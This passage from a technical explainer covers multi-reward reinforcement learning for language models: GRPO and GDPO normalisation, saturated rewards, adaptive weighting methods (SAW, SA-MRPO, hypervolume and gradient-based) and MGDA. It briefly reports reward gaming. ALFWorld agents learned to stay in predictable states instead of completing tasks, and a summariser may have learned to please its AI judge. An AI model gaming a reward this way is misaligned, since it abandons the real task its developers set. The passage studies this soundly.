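| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.63 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |
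| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |

Only the first rollout shows the new skill, which puts it 0.03 above the group's average on the new reward. It is also 0.03 below average on the saturated reward, so the two differences cancel and the rollout has no effect on training. The second rollout is reinforced most strongly because of a random difference of 0.03.

This is partly bad luck. If the first two rollouts swapped their saturated rewards, the first would get +1.63 and the second −1.09. Noise unrelated to the new skill helps as often as it hurts, so over many prompts it mostly makes learning slower and less steady. He et al. say this noise biases the direction of the update. That is true of a single batch, but much less clearly true of the average over many batches.

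The example also depends on the new reward being very small. If the first rollout had earned 1 instead of 0.04, its advantage would be +1.73 and the noise would hardly matter. Under GRPO, a saturated reward normally loses influence as its spread shrinks. It is still a problem when the new reward is just as small, or when the saturated one has a much larger scale.

GDPO can fail even when the new signal is large, because it scales every reward to the same spread. In an example from He et al., it inflates deviations of ±0.05 to ±1.41. The rewards below reproduce that effect, and the GDPO column shows the sum before the batch step.

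| Rollout | Saturated reward | New reward | GRPO advantage | Saturated, normalised | New, normalised | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1.71 | −1.41 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.34 | +1.41 | −0.58 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO correctly favours the first rollout, and GDPO favours the second. GDPO would produce the same sums for the first table, because normalisation removes the difference between a new reward of 0.04 and one of 0.40.

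The saturated reward also reduces the new reward's influence in a steadier way. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and both vary in every group, GDPO's batch step divides the sum of their normalised values by 1.41, so the new reward has 71% of the influence it would have alone.

He et al. describe each saturated reward under GDPO as keeping an equal share of the advantage, however little information it carries. This is true of graded scores, which nearly always differ a little between rollouts, but not of pass-or-fail rewards (0 or 1). *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward contributes nothing when every rollout in a group succeeds. At a success rate of 99%, only about 4% of groups of four contain a failure, so the reward contributes nothing for most prompts but has its full influence on the rest.

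In He and colleagues' own GDPO runs, fixed weights did harm mainly by delaying when the model learned the format. It learned the format sooner with adaptive weights, but all the versions ended at similar levels on both rewards.

### Is the remaining variation noise?

The argument depends on the small differences in a saturated reward being meaningless. In the tool-calling experiment they probably weren't. The correctness reward there is an exact rule. For a single call with three parameters, it awards up to five points and rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. One wrong value leaves four points and lowers the reward from 3 to

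$$6 \times \frac{4}{5} - 3 = 1.8$$

A wrong value can make the call fail, so this is a real difference in quality, unless the reference answer is wrong or there is more than one right answer. It can still hold back the format objective. A response with the right format and one wrong value gets 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, while a perfect call in the wrong format gets 3. GRPO gives the second a higher advantage because of the scale of the two rewards, not because of noise.

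He and colleagues measured saturation by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient for correctness fell almost to zero. But the measure needs positive rewards, so their method first adds 3 to the correctness reward. This raises the mean without changing the spread, which, as they acknowledge, compresses the coefficient. If the correctness reward averages 2.5 before the shift and has a standard deviation of 0.3, its coefficient after the shift is about 5%. A format reward with a 90% success rate also has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the two rewards would have equal influence in a plain sum.

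The noise explanation is stronger for learned rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each score as true quality $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The share of the variation that reflects quality is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. Early in training, true quality might have a standard deviation of 0.2 within a group, so 98% of the variance in the scores would come from real differences in quality. If the responses become so alike that the standard deviation of true quality drops to 0.01, only 10% would. The judge is as accurate as before, but the differences it has to detect are now smaller than its errors.

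The paper's experiment with a learned reward fits this account. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised a Llama model's win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the experiment didn't test whether the harm from normalisation grows as a reward saturates.

Estimating a reward from a sample of people can also add noise. If 10% of 100 people chose an answer, the standard error of that share is 3 percentage points, so two answers whose rewards differ by 0.03 may be equally popular. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to make recommendations, shows that GRPO turns such differences into full-sized advantages whose sign depends on who happened to respond. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than of each group, keeps these advantages small. Rewards of 0 or 1 limit the problem because their standard deviation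 in a group of eight is either zero or between 0.354 and 0.535, so normalisation can't magnify a tiny difference.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by setting the length reward to zero for an arbitrary 10% or 30% of responses. Training on clean rewards had raised correctness by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Under GDPO, corrupting 10% of the length rewards lowered correctness by 0.2 points compared with clean rewards, and corrupting 30% lowered it by 5.9. Noise in one reward can therefore undo about half of the progress on another, though in this test that took 30% corruption. Each figure comes from a single run.

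A developer can check a judge by having it score the same responses several times. If the scores for one response vary as much as the scores for different responses, the remaining variation between responses is mostly noise. The check doesn't catch a consistent bias, because the judge gives the same wrong score each time.

### Low variance because the model never succeeds

A reward also varies little when every rollout fails. In that case the policy hasn't mastered the objective, and lowering its weight would be a mistake.

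Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also earned a small reward for predicting what it would observe next, which was meant to speed up learning. In a group where every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. If the prediction reward $q_j$ with weight $w$ supplies nearly all the remaining variation, the advantage becomes

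$$A_j = \frac{w\,(q_j - \bar{q})}{w\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_j - \bar{q}}{\sigma_q}$$

where $\bar{q}$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of $q$. The weight cancels, so making the side reward smaller doesn't reduce its influence on that group.

The experiments matched the algebra. Agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 finished with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. In the collapsed runs, they learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

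This setting was unusually harsh because the algorithm normalised over every step of four long attempts, up to 200 values at once, and advantages reached magnitudes of 7 to 9. With one score per attempt, they couldn't have exceeded 1.5. GDPO would also usually keep the weight from cancelling, because it applies weights after normalising each reward. But if nearly every group in the batch failed, its final normalisation across the batch would scale the prediction reward back up.

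The average reward helps distinguish mastery from failure, since it is high for one and low for the other, but it can also mislead. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is 0.5 and rewards vary widely across the batch. But they don't vary within any group, so GRPO gets no learning signal.

An average reward below the maximum doesn't always mean the policy can improve. In some of Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, the length reward started falling from the first token, so only an empty response could have earned the full reward. Faulty reference answers would also keep a correctness reward below its maximum, however good the policy became.

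### Why a saturated reward may still be needed

Suppose nearly all of a model's responses are safe, and the developer cuts the weight on safety to concentrate on correctness. In a group of eight responses, four are correct, and one of those is unsafe. Under GDPO, the unsafe response gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for safety. With equal weights, the total is −1.65, so training discourages the response. If the developer cuts the safety weight to 0.1, the total becomes +0.74, and training makes the unsafe response more likely.

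The safety reward has no effect on groups in which every response is safe. It matters again when the policy starts producing unsafe responses, which is when a low safety weight does the most harm. Rare failures may not appear in the samples at all. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an unsafe response.

One way to keep a saturated group active is to add artificial failures to it. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, adding one response with a reward of 0 to eight correct ones gives each correct response an advantage of +0.33. Adding more artificial failures increases the advantage, but the paper reports that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance.

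An objective can also get worse while its average reward stays close to the maximum. If one response in 100 is too long, for example, the average length reward is still 0.99. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics run, the average length reward under GRPO stayed near the maximum to the end, but after about 400 steps the longest response in each batch began to grow sharply and correctness declined. Under GDPO, the longest responses kept getting shorter.

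Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a method that lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. The method doesn't require the policy to preserve what it has already learned. Compared with GDPO, one setting raised average correctness from 0.448 to 0.533 but lowered the length reward from 0.997 to 0.923, averaged over three runs. That may well be a good trade for length. If the average of a safety reward scored 0 or 1 fell from 0.997 to 0.923, however, unsafe responses would rise from 3 to 77 per 1,000.

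## How can the weights adapt during training?

Developers can plan the weight changes before training starts or compute new weights from measurements taken during training. Planning is simpler, and several projects do it.

### Schedules planned in advance

*ToolRL* (2025), the source of the tool-calling task on which Liu and colleagues tested GDPO, describes two schedules that emphasize format early and correctness later. One cuts the correctness reward to a third of its normal size for the first $s$ steps, then restores it and halves the format reward. The correctness reward's range is therefore twice the format reward's at first and 12 times as large afterwards. The other schedule starts with the two rewards on equal scales and gradually moves them to their normal scales.

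*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) moves each weight from an early value to a late one along an S-shaped curve. The weight on correctness, for example, rises from 0.15 to 0.45. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) introduces the criteria of a rubric one at a time, giving the newest criterion half of the weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. This split is meant to keep the model from losing what it has learned. With five criteria in use, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.125.

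A schedule can also replace one goal with another. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained models to turn an image into a short list of facts and then answer a question from the list alone. In their formula, the weight on answering from the image and on using the right format falls from 1 to 0 during a warm-up period, while the weight on the rewards for the list rises from 0 to 1. The format reward has no influence after the warm-up.

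Planning a schedule requires knowing which objective the model will learn first and roughly when. That order differs between tasks and models, so some researchers use the training data to set the weights.

### SAW: weights from relative variation

He and colleagues call their method Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW). It gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot relative to their average. At each training step:

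1. Collect the scores of every rollout in the batch. If a reward can be zero or negative, subtract its lowest possible value first.
2. For each reward, compute the coefficient of variation, $\text{CV}_k = \sigma_k/(\mu_k + \delta)$, where $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are the standard deviation and mean over the whole batch and $\delta$ is a small constant.
3. Divide each coefficient by the sum of all of them:

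$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\text{CV}_1 + \dots + \text{CV}_n}$$

4. With GRPO, multiply the raw rewards by these weights and add them. With GDPO, multiply the separately normalised advantages by $n\,\omega_k$, so that the weights average 1.

SAW computes its statistics over the whole batch because those from a single group reflect the difficulty of its prompt as much as the state of the model. It stores no information between steps, and it uses equal weights if every coefficient is close to zero.

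Suppose a tool-calling model is almost always correct but gets the format right only 20% of the time. The coefficients are then about 0.05 for correctness and 2.0 for format, so format receives 97% of the weight.

He and colleagues compared SAW with equal weights and with the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues, which is described below. These are the average accuracies on the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark:

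| Model and base method | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW came first in every row, but its lead over equal weights ranges from 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each figure averages four evaluations of a trained model, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs. He et al. also argue that reweighting alone recovers most of GDPO's advantage over GRPO. That fits the results for the smaller model, but GDPO scored below GRPO with the larger one.

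On Reddit summaries, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same AI judge scored the summaries in training and in testing, so part of the gain could come from learning what that particular judge scores highly.

The strongest argument for SAW is probably that it adds little training time. It lengthened each training step by 0.9% to 2.7%, while the gradient-based method lengthened it by 159% to 189%. With GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, a step took 119 seconds with equal weights, 122 with SAW and 344 with gradient-based weights. SAW uses only averages of scores that training has already computed, whereas the gradient-based method requires an extra pass through the model for each reward.

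### What the coefficient of variation responds to

For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The coefficient is 4.4 at a 5% success rate and 0.23 at 95%. SAW therefore gives more weight to rewards with rare successes, whether or not the policy can learn from them. If a faulty checker passed 5% of responses at random while the model solved half of its mathematics problems, the random reward would get 81% of the weight under GDPO.

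The effect is milder with GRPO, because a rare reward also has a small standard deviation within each group. If every prompt has the same success rate, multiplying the weight by this standard deviation gives an effective weight proportional to $1-p$. The random reward would have about twice the influence of correctness, rather than more than four times.

Very rare successes can make the weights jump. Each tool-calling batch in He and colleagues' work contained 2,048 rollouts. If no rollout earns a given pass-or-fail reward, that reward's coefficient is zero, but a single success raises it to 45. If a second reward has a 50% success rate, the rare one then takes 98% of the weight. After GDPO's batch step, the rare reward alone would give the successful rollout an advantage of about 35, compared with 1.8 under equal weights. This is an extreme case, but it's a good reason to cap the weights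 or average them over several steps.

In the noise test by Wang, Chen and colleagues, corrupting 30% of the length rewards lowered correctness by 2.3 points under SAW and by 5.9 under GDPO. This fits the formula, which gives a low coefficient to a reward that most responses still receive. The test doesn't cover a noisy reward that few responses receive.

A more basic problem is that the coefficient depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score changes neither GRPO's advantages nor GDPO's, but it changes SAW's weights. Counting failures instead of successes reverses them:

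| Success rate | Scores of 0 and 1 | Scores of 1 and 2 | Failures scored 1, successes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.95 |

The last column matters because the idea came from methods that minimise losses, where zero means perfect performance. In *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations*, Groenendijk, Gevers and colleagues (2020) weighted several losses for image tasks by how much each had varied during training. They hypothesise that a loss "has been satisfied when its variance has decreased towards zero". They also say that the coefficient requires a scale with a meaningful zero, and they first divide each loss by its own past average. A falling mean raises the coefficient, so their rule encourages objectives whose losses are improving quickly. When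 a reward improves, its mean rises, which lowers the coefficient instead.

He and colleagues reply that their offset, which makes every reward positive, keeps the rewards in the same order, and they consider that sufficient. They add that it caused no trouble in their experiments because they knew the rewards' bounds. But the weights are proportional to the coefficients, so the coefficients' sizes matter as well as their order. Suppose a reward is 1 for 20% of responses and 0 for the rest, and a developer adds a penalty of −10 for an error that never occurs. The lowest possible value is now −10, so the offset grows and the coefficient drops from 2.0 to 0.04, although no raw score has changed.

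Learned reward models are harder still to handle, because their scores often have no known lower bound and a score of zero is arbitrary. As a substitute for the bound, He and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in the batch, or else rescaling the scores to a fixed range. With either method, one outlier could shift the weights.

They handle priorities with a separate weight $\alpha_k$ for each objective, which multiplies SAW's weight:

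$$s_j = \sum_k \omega_k\,\alpha_k\,r_{k,j}$$

Multiplying a reward by $\alpha_k$ doesn't change its coefficient of variation, so a developer can set priorities without affecting SAW's measurement. But each priority is still multiplied by SAW's weight. Suppose a developer uses SAW with GDPO and gives safety three times the priority of correctness. If 99% of responses are safe and 50% are correct, the coefficients of variation are 0.10 and 1, and the final ratio of safety to correctness is 0.3 to 1. The developer would need a priority of about 30 to get the intended 3 to 1 ratio, and about 95 once safety reached 99.9%.

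He and colleagues tested SAW with two rewards only, and list larger sets as an open question.

### Weights from the room left to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues measure saturation directly. Their method is called Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization (SA-MRPO). It first computes how far the average reward has moved from its lowest possible value towards its highest:

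$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch. The method then reduces each priority weight according to the remaining room:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

It multiplies GDPO's separately normalised advantages by these weights, adds them and normalises the sum across the batch. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary GDPO. Adding a constant to a reward shifts its bounds too, so the weights stay the same. A rare success can't raise a weight above its priority value.

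Suppose the length reward has reached 0.95 of its range and the correctness reward 0.45. Correctness then has 11 times as much room left to improve (0.55 versus 0.05). With equal priorities, correctness gets 1.8 times the weight of length at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 6 times at $\gamma = 0.75$.

This can turn a reinforced response into a discouraged one. In a group of four, let one response be short but wrong, another long but correct, and the other two long and wrong. The short response gets +1.73 for length and −0.58 for correctness, so GDPO reinforces it. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the sign flips when $\gamma$ exceeds

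$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln (b_2/b_1)}$$

where $\chi$ is the size of the weighted positive advantage divided by that of the negative one, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the remaining room on the more and less saturated objectives. In this case $\chi = 3$ and $\gamma^* = \ln 3/\ln 11 \approx 0.46$. At $\gamma = 0.75$, training discourages the short wrong answer.

The mathematics experiments compared SA-MRPO with equally weighted GDPO in three training set-ups, with five benchmarks each. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME 2024, where it scored 16.5% against GDPO's 11.5%. In 10 of the comparisons, a larger share of its responses ran past 4,000 tokens, though that share never exceeded 1.7%. In coding, SA-MRPO passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but on two of those three it also produced more programs that crashed or failed to compile.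 These comparisons used one training run per method.

A separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used two or three runs per method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | – | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW with GDPO | 47.4% | 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 2.1 | 856 |

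SA-MRPO was more accurate than the original model, with answers well under half as long. It beat SAW by 2.5 points at the same length, which suggests an improvement but isn't large compared with the variation between runs. The comparison with GDPO is harder to interpret because SA-MRPO's answers are 76% longer, and giving length a lower fixed weight might also have produced longer and more accurate answers.

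Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 raised average correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. So $\gamma$ works much like a priority weight, though its meaning is less obvious. The best value also depended on the model. In a series of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy.

The method treats all unearned reward as room to improve, so a reward the policy can't raise further keeps a high weight for the whole run.

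### Scaling all the rewards by hypervolume

The first of two methods from Lu and colleagues is for developers who already have priority weights. After each training step, it evaluates the model on a validation set and measures how much the result adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. The next step multiplies every combined reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

where $\Delta\text{HV}$ is the hypervolume contribution. The factor is 0.5 if the model adds nothing to the front, and it approaches 2 for a very large contribution. A contribution of 0.03 gives 0.545. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5 because a factor of zero made responses longer and less accurate.

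This method multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights never change, even though it is described as weight adaptation. With REINFORCE, a larger factor makes the update larger. With standard GRPO, the factor should have almost no effect, because normalisation cancels it. It could still matter if the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward after applying the factor, because the factor would then change the balance between the rewards and the penalty.

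Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and averaged the results over each run's front. When accuracy had the largest weight, adding the method to REINFORCE raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5%, shortened responses from 837 to 827 tokens and raised clarity from 0.977 to 0.988. With equal weights, it made accuracy and clarity worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that the factor was higher in that setting and made the updates too aggressive.

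GRPO also improved on all three measures when accuracy had the largest weight, with accuracy rising from 83.2% to 85.0%. Since the factor should cancel there, the improvement probably reflects chance or a detail of the implementation. The method didn't clearly speed up training. On average, it needed 2.5 fewer steps to reach its front with GRPO, but 1.7 more with REINFORCE.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a later method that smooths the hypervolume gain over time to avoid overreacting to a single lucky result.

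### Weights from gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method does change the ratios. It is for cases in which nobody has specified priorities. For each objective $i$, it computes the gradient $\nabla J_i$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that objective's average reward fastest. It then measures how well this direction agrees with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

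The dot product is large when objective $i$ has a large gradient of its own and when improving it also helps the others. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the constant $\mu$ control how fast the weights move.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (0, −1) for conciseness. The gradients sum to (3, 0), and their dot products with that sum are 6, 3 and 0. Conciseness gets 0 because its dot product with clarity, −1, cancels its dot product with itself, 1. If $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, equal weights become 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 after one step. The changes accumulate, so an objective whose gradient keeps aligning with the others gains weight throughout training.

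Lu and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the policy hasn't learned an objective enough, but the gradient can also be small when the policy has barely begun to learn. Suppose a single parameter controls the success rate $p$ through an S-shaped curve. The gradient is then $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and equally small at 5% and 95%. So this method may neglect a skill at 5%, just when SAW would give it the most weight. The reward's units also matter, because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its gradient by 10 and the contribution of its own gradient to $I_i$ by 100.

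To save time, Lu and colleagues computed the gradients from the model's middle layers only. They also effectively turned off clipping, because clipping breaks the link between the combined update and the separate gradients, and left the KL penalty out of the rewards. Training took 24 hours on average, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method on the same hardware.

These are their results with GRPO, again averaged over each run's front:

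| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adaptive run matched the best fixed run on accuracy with 22% fewer tokens. However, all four runs used a falling learning rate and no effective clipping. In the hypervolume experiments, which had a constant learning rate and normal clipping, a run with fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 reached 83.7% accuracy, used 650 tokens and scored 0.970 on clarity, nearly matching the adaptive run. Much of the difference in the table may therefore come from training settings that worked poorly with fixed weights.

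With GRPO, the gradient-based method took an average of 62.6 steps to reach its Pareto front, compared with 71.5 for fixed weights. That is 12% fewer steps, but each step takes more than twice as long, so training takes longer overall. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy.

The ratio between two weights provably stays bounded if the learning rates add up to a finite total. The bound grows exponentially with that total, so no weight can reach zero, but the balance can still become very uneven. The weights also settle under the same conditions, because later changes get smaller.

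### What a moving weight does to the goal

Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the average reward on objective $k$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. At step $t$, plain policy-gradient training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_k w_k(t)\,\nabla J_k(\theta_t)$$

Suppose the weights approach final values $w_k^*$ and the parameters settle at $\theta^*$. The update must then be zero:

$$\sum_k w_k^*\,\nabla J_k(\theta^*) = 0$$

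This is also the condition for a stationary point of a fixed weighted sum with weights $w_k^*$. So once an adaptive run settles, training the finished model further with those weights held fixed would not change it. If the weights are all positive, the model is also Pareto-stationary, as *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) notes for weighted sums in general.

A stationary point needn't be a maximum, though. Suppose a model has one adjustable setting $x$ between 0 and 1, and its average rewards are $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$. At the midpoint, both rewards are 0.25. With equal fixed weights, the total is 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at either end. The midpoint is stationary but has the lowest total, so after any small change in $x$, training moves to one end.

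Suppose each objective is now weighted by the square of its remaining room, as in SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 2$ but without the normalisation. At $x = 0.6$, the rewards are 0.36 and 0.16, and the weights are 0.41 and 0.71. The first objective pushes $x$ up with a strength of 0.41 × 1.2 = 0.49, and the second pushes it down with 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.56, so training returns to the midpoint. Adaptive weights can thus keep training at a compromise in a dented part of the front, where fixed weights would move it away. This works only because the model in the example can't choose at random between the two ends, which would average 0.5 on each reward.

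In this case, the moving weights still follow a fixed goal. For rewards between 0 and 1, and again without normalisation, SA-MRPO's update is the one that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\,(1 - J_k)^{\gamma+1}$$

up to a constant factor. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary weighted sum. As $\gamma$ grows, the objective with the largest shortfall dominates, much as in Tchebycheff scalarisation, and the priority weights matter less and less. A developer who wants balanced results may well prefer this goal to a weighted sum, but should know that $\gamma$ changes the goal as well as the speed of learning.

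SAW has a similar fixed goal when all the rewards are 0 or 1, because the coefficient then depends only on the average. With graded rewards, two models with the same average rewards can have different spreads and so get different weights. Gradient-based weights also depend on the path training took, because they accumulate over the whole run.

All of this is only approximate under GRPO, because its normalisation changes how much each prompt counts, by an amount that depends on the weights. For GDPO-style methods, Wang, Chen and colleagues write the first update on a batch as a weighted sum of gradients, but each gradient comes from a normalised reward. If the weights and the policy stop changing, the policy is therefore at a stationary point of GDPO with the final weights. Most runs, however, stop after a set number of steps, when both may still be changing.

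Adapting the weights changes the path of training and often the final trade-off between rewards. With fixed weights on meaningful rewards, a developer can specify how much brevity should make up for a loss of correctness. With SAW, that amount depends on how much the scores vary. In Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method, it comes from trying to raise the unweighted sum of all the objectives. This in effect gives every objective equal priority in whatever units its reward uses, even though the method assumes no human preferences.

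Some adaptive weights, such as those in DVAO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, change only the size of the update and leave the exchange rates between the raw rewards as the developer set them. Changing the update size alone may help, since DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 39.0% for the ordinary weighted sum.

A developer can also set a target and let the weight adjust to reach it. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model trained with five rewards to suggest follow-up edits to an image. Only the weights on length and diversity change during training. After each batch, the method measures the average length reward and the share of outputs with too little diversity, then adjusts the two weights to bring these measurements closer to their targets.

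## Can every update improve all objectives at once?

Training on a weighted sum raises the sum, but individual terms can still fall. If an update adds 0.3 to conciseness and takes 0.1 from correctness, the total goes up. Lu and Jiang call it "cross-objective interference" when training on a combined score improves some objectives while another declines. They derived a condition for when a single update causes this interference, and other researchers have designed updates meant to avoid it.

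### The covariance law

For a single prompt, let $s(y)$ be the combined score of response $y$. Lu and Jiang analyse an idealised update with a small step size $\eta$, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As before, the resulting policy is optimal under a KL penalty, here with the current policy as the reference.

For small $\eta$, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, so the new probability of a response is approximately

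$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\left[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\right]$$

where $p$ is the current policy and $\bar{s}$ its average score. Responses that score above average become more likely. Multiplying both sides by the reward $r_m(y)$ for objective $m$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in that objective's average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[r_m\,(s - \bar{s})\right] = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

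With many prompts, the covariance is averaged over them, so to first order an objective improves only if responses with a higher combined score also tend to have a higher reward on that objective. In a weighted sum, even an objective with a positive weight can have a negative covariance if its reward is negatively correlated with the other rewards, as in the earlier example where rewarding brevity produced longer answers.

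Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that gives only two responses. Suppose one is correct but long and untidy, and the other is wrong but short and clearly laid out. The weights are 0.4 for correctness and 0.3 each for conciseness and clarity.

| Response | Probability | Correctness | Conciseness | Clarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long, untidy | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
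| Wrong, short, clear | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The covariance between correctness and the score is 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.032. With $\eta = 1$, the law therefore predicts that one update will lower average correctness by 0.032. The exact update raises the probability of the wrong response from 0.2 to 0.234, so correctness falls by 0.034, while the average score rises from 0.440 to 0.447. After 20 updates, correctness has fallen to 0.07 and the average score has risen to 0.59. Correctness falls even though it has the largest of the three weights, because the other two rewards together outweigh it.

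The sign of the covariance can change as the policy changes. Suppose the policy also gives a correct, short and clear response 1% of the time, with a score of 1. Correctness then falls from 0.80 to about 0.64 over the first six updates, because probability shifts from the long response to the wrong one. The best response then becomes the most likely, and correctness rises towards 1. A decline in one objective therefore doesn't prove that the objectives are incompatible.

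Clipping removes some terms from the update, but Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if the removed part is small compared with the improvement the unclipped update would have made. The law's larger idealisation is that each response's probability can change freely. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that shortens the answer to one question can also shorten the answers to others.

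### A direction that improves everything

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s average reward with respect to the shared parameters. A small step in direction $d$ changes that average in proportion to the dot product $g_i \cdot d$, so the step improves every objective if $d$ has a positive dot product with every gradient.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds such a direction whenever one exists. It considers all the weighted averages of the gradients, which together form their convex hull, and picks the shortest:

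$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for conciseness and (−1, 1) for accuracy. Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. Their convex hull is the horizontal line segment between the two points, at a height of 1. Its closest point to the origin is (0, 1), which comes from weights of 0.2 on conciseness and 0.8 on accuracy.

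| Update | Direction | Rate of change in conciseness | Rate of change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | +7 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |

This works in general because the shortest vector $d$ satisfies $g_i \cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$ for every objective. If the dot product were smaller for some objective, moving slightly from $d$ towards $g_i$ would give a shorter vector that is still in the hull, which contradicts the choice of $d$. Every objective therefore improves unless $d$ is zero. In that case, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the model is Pareto-stationary and the algorithm stops.

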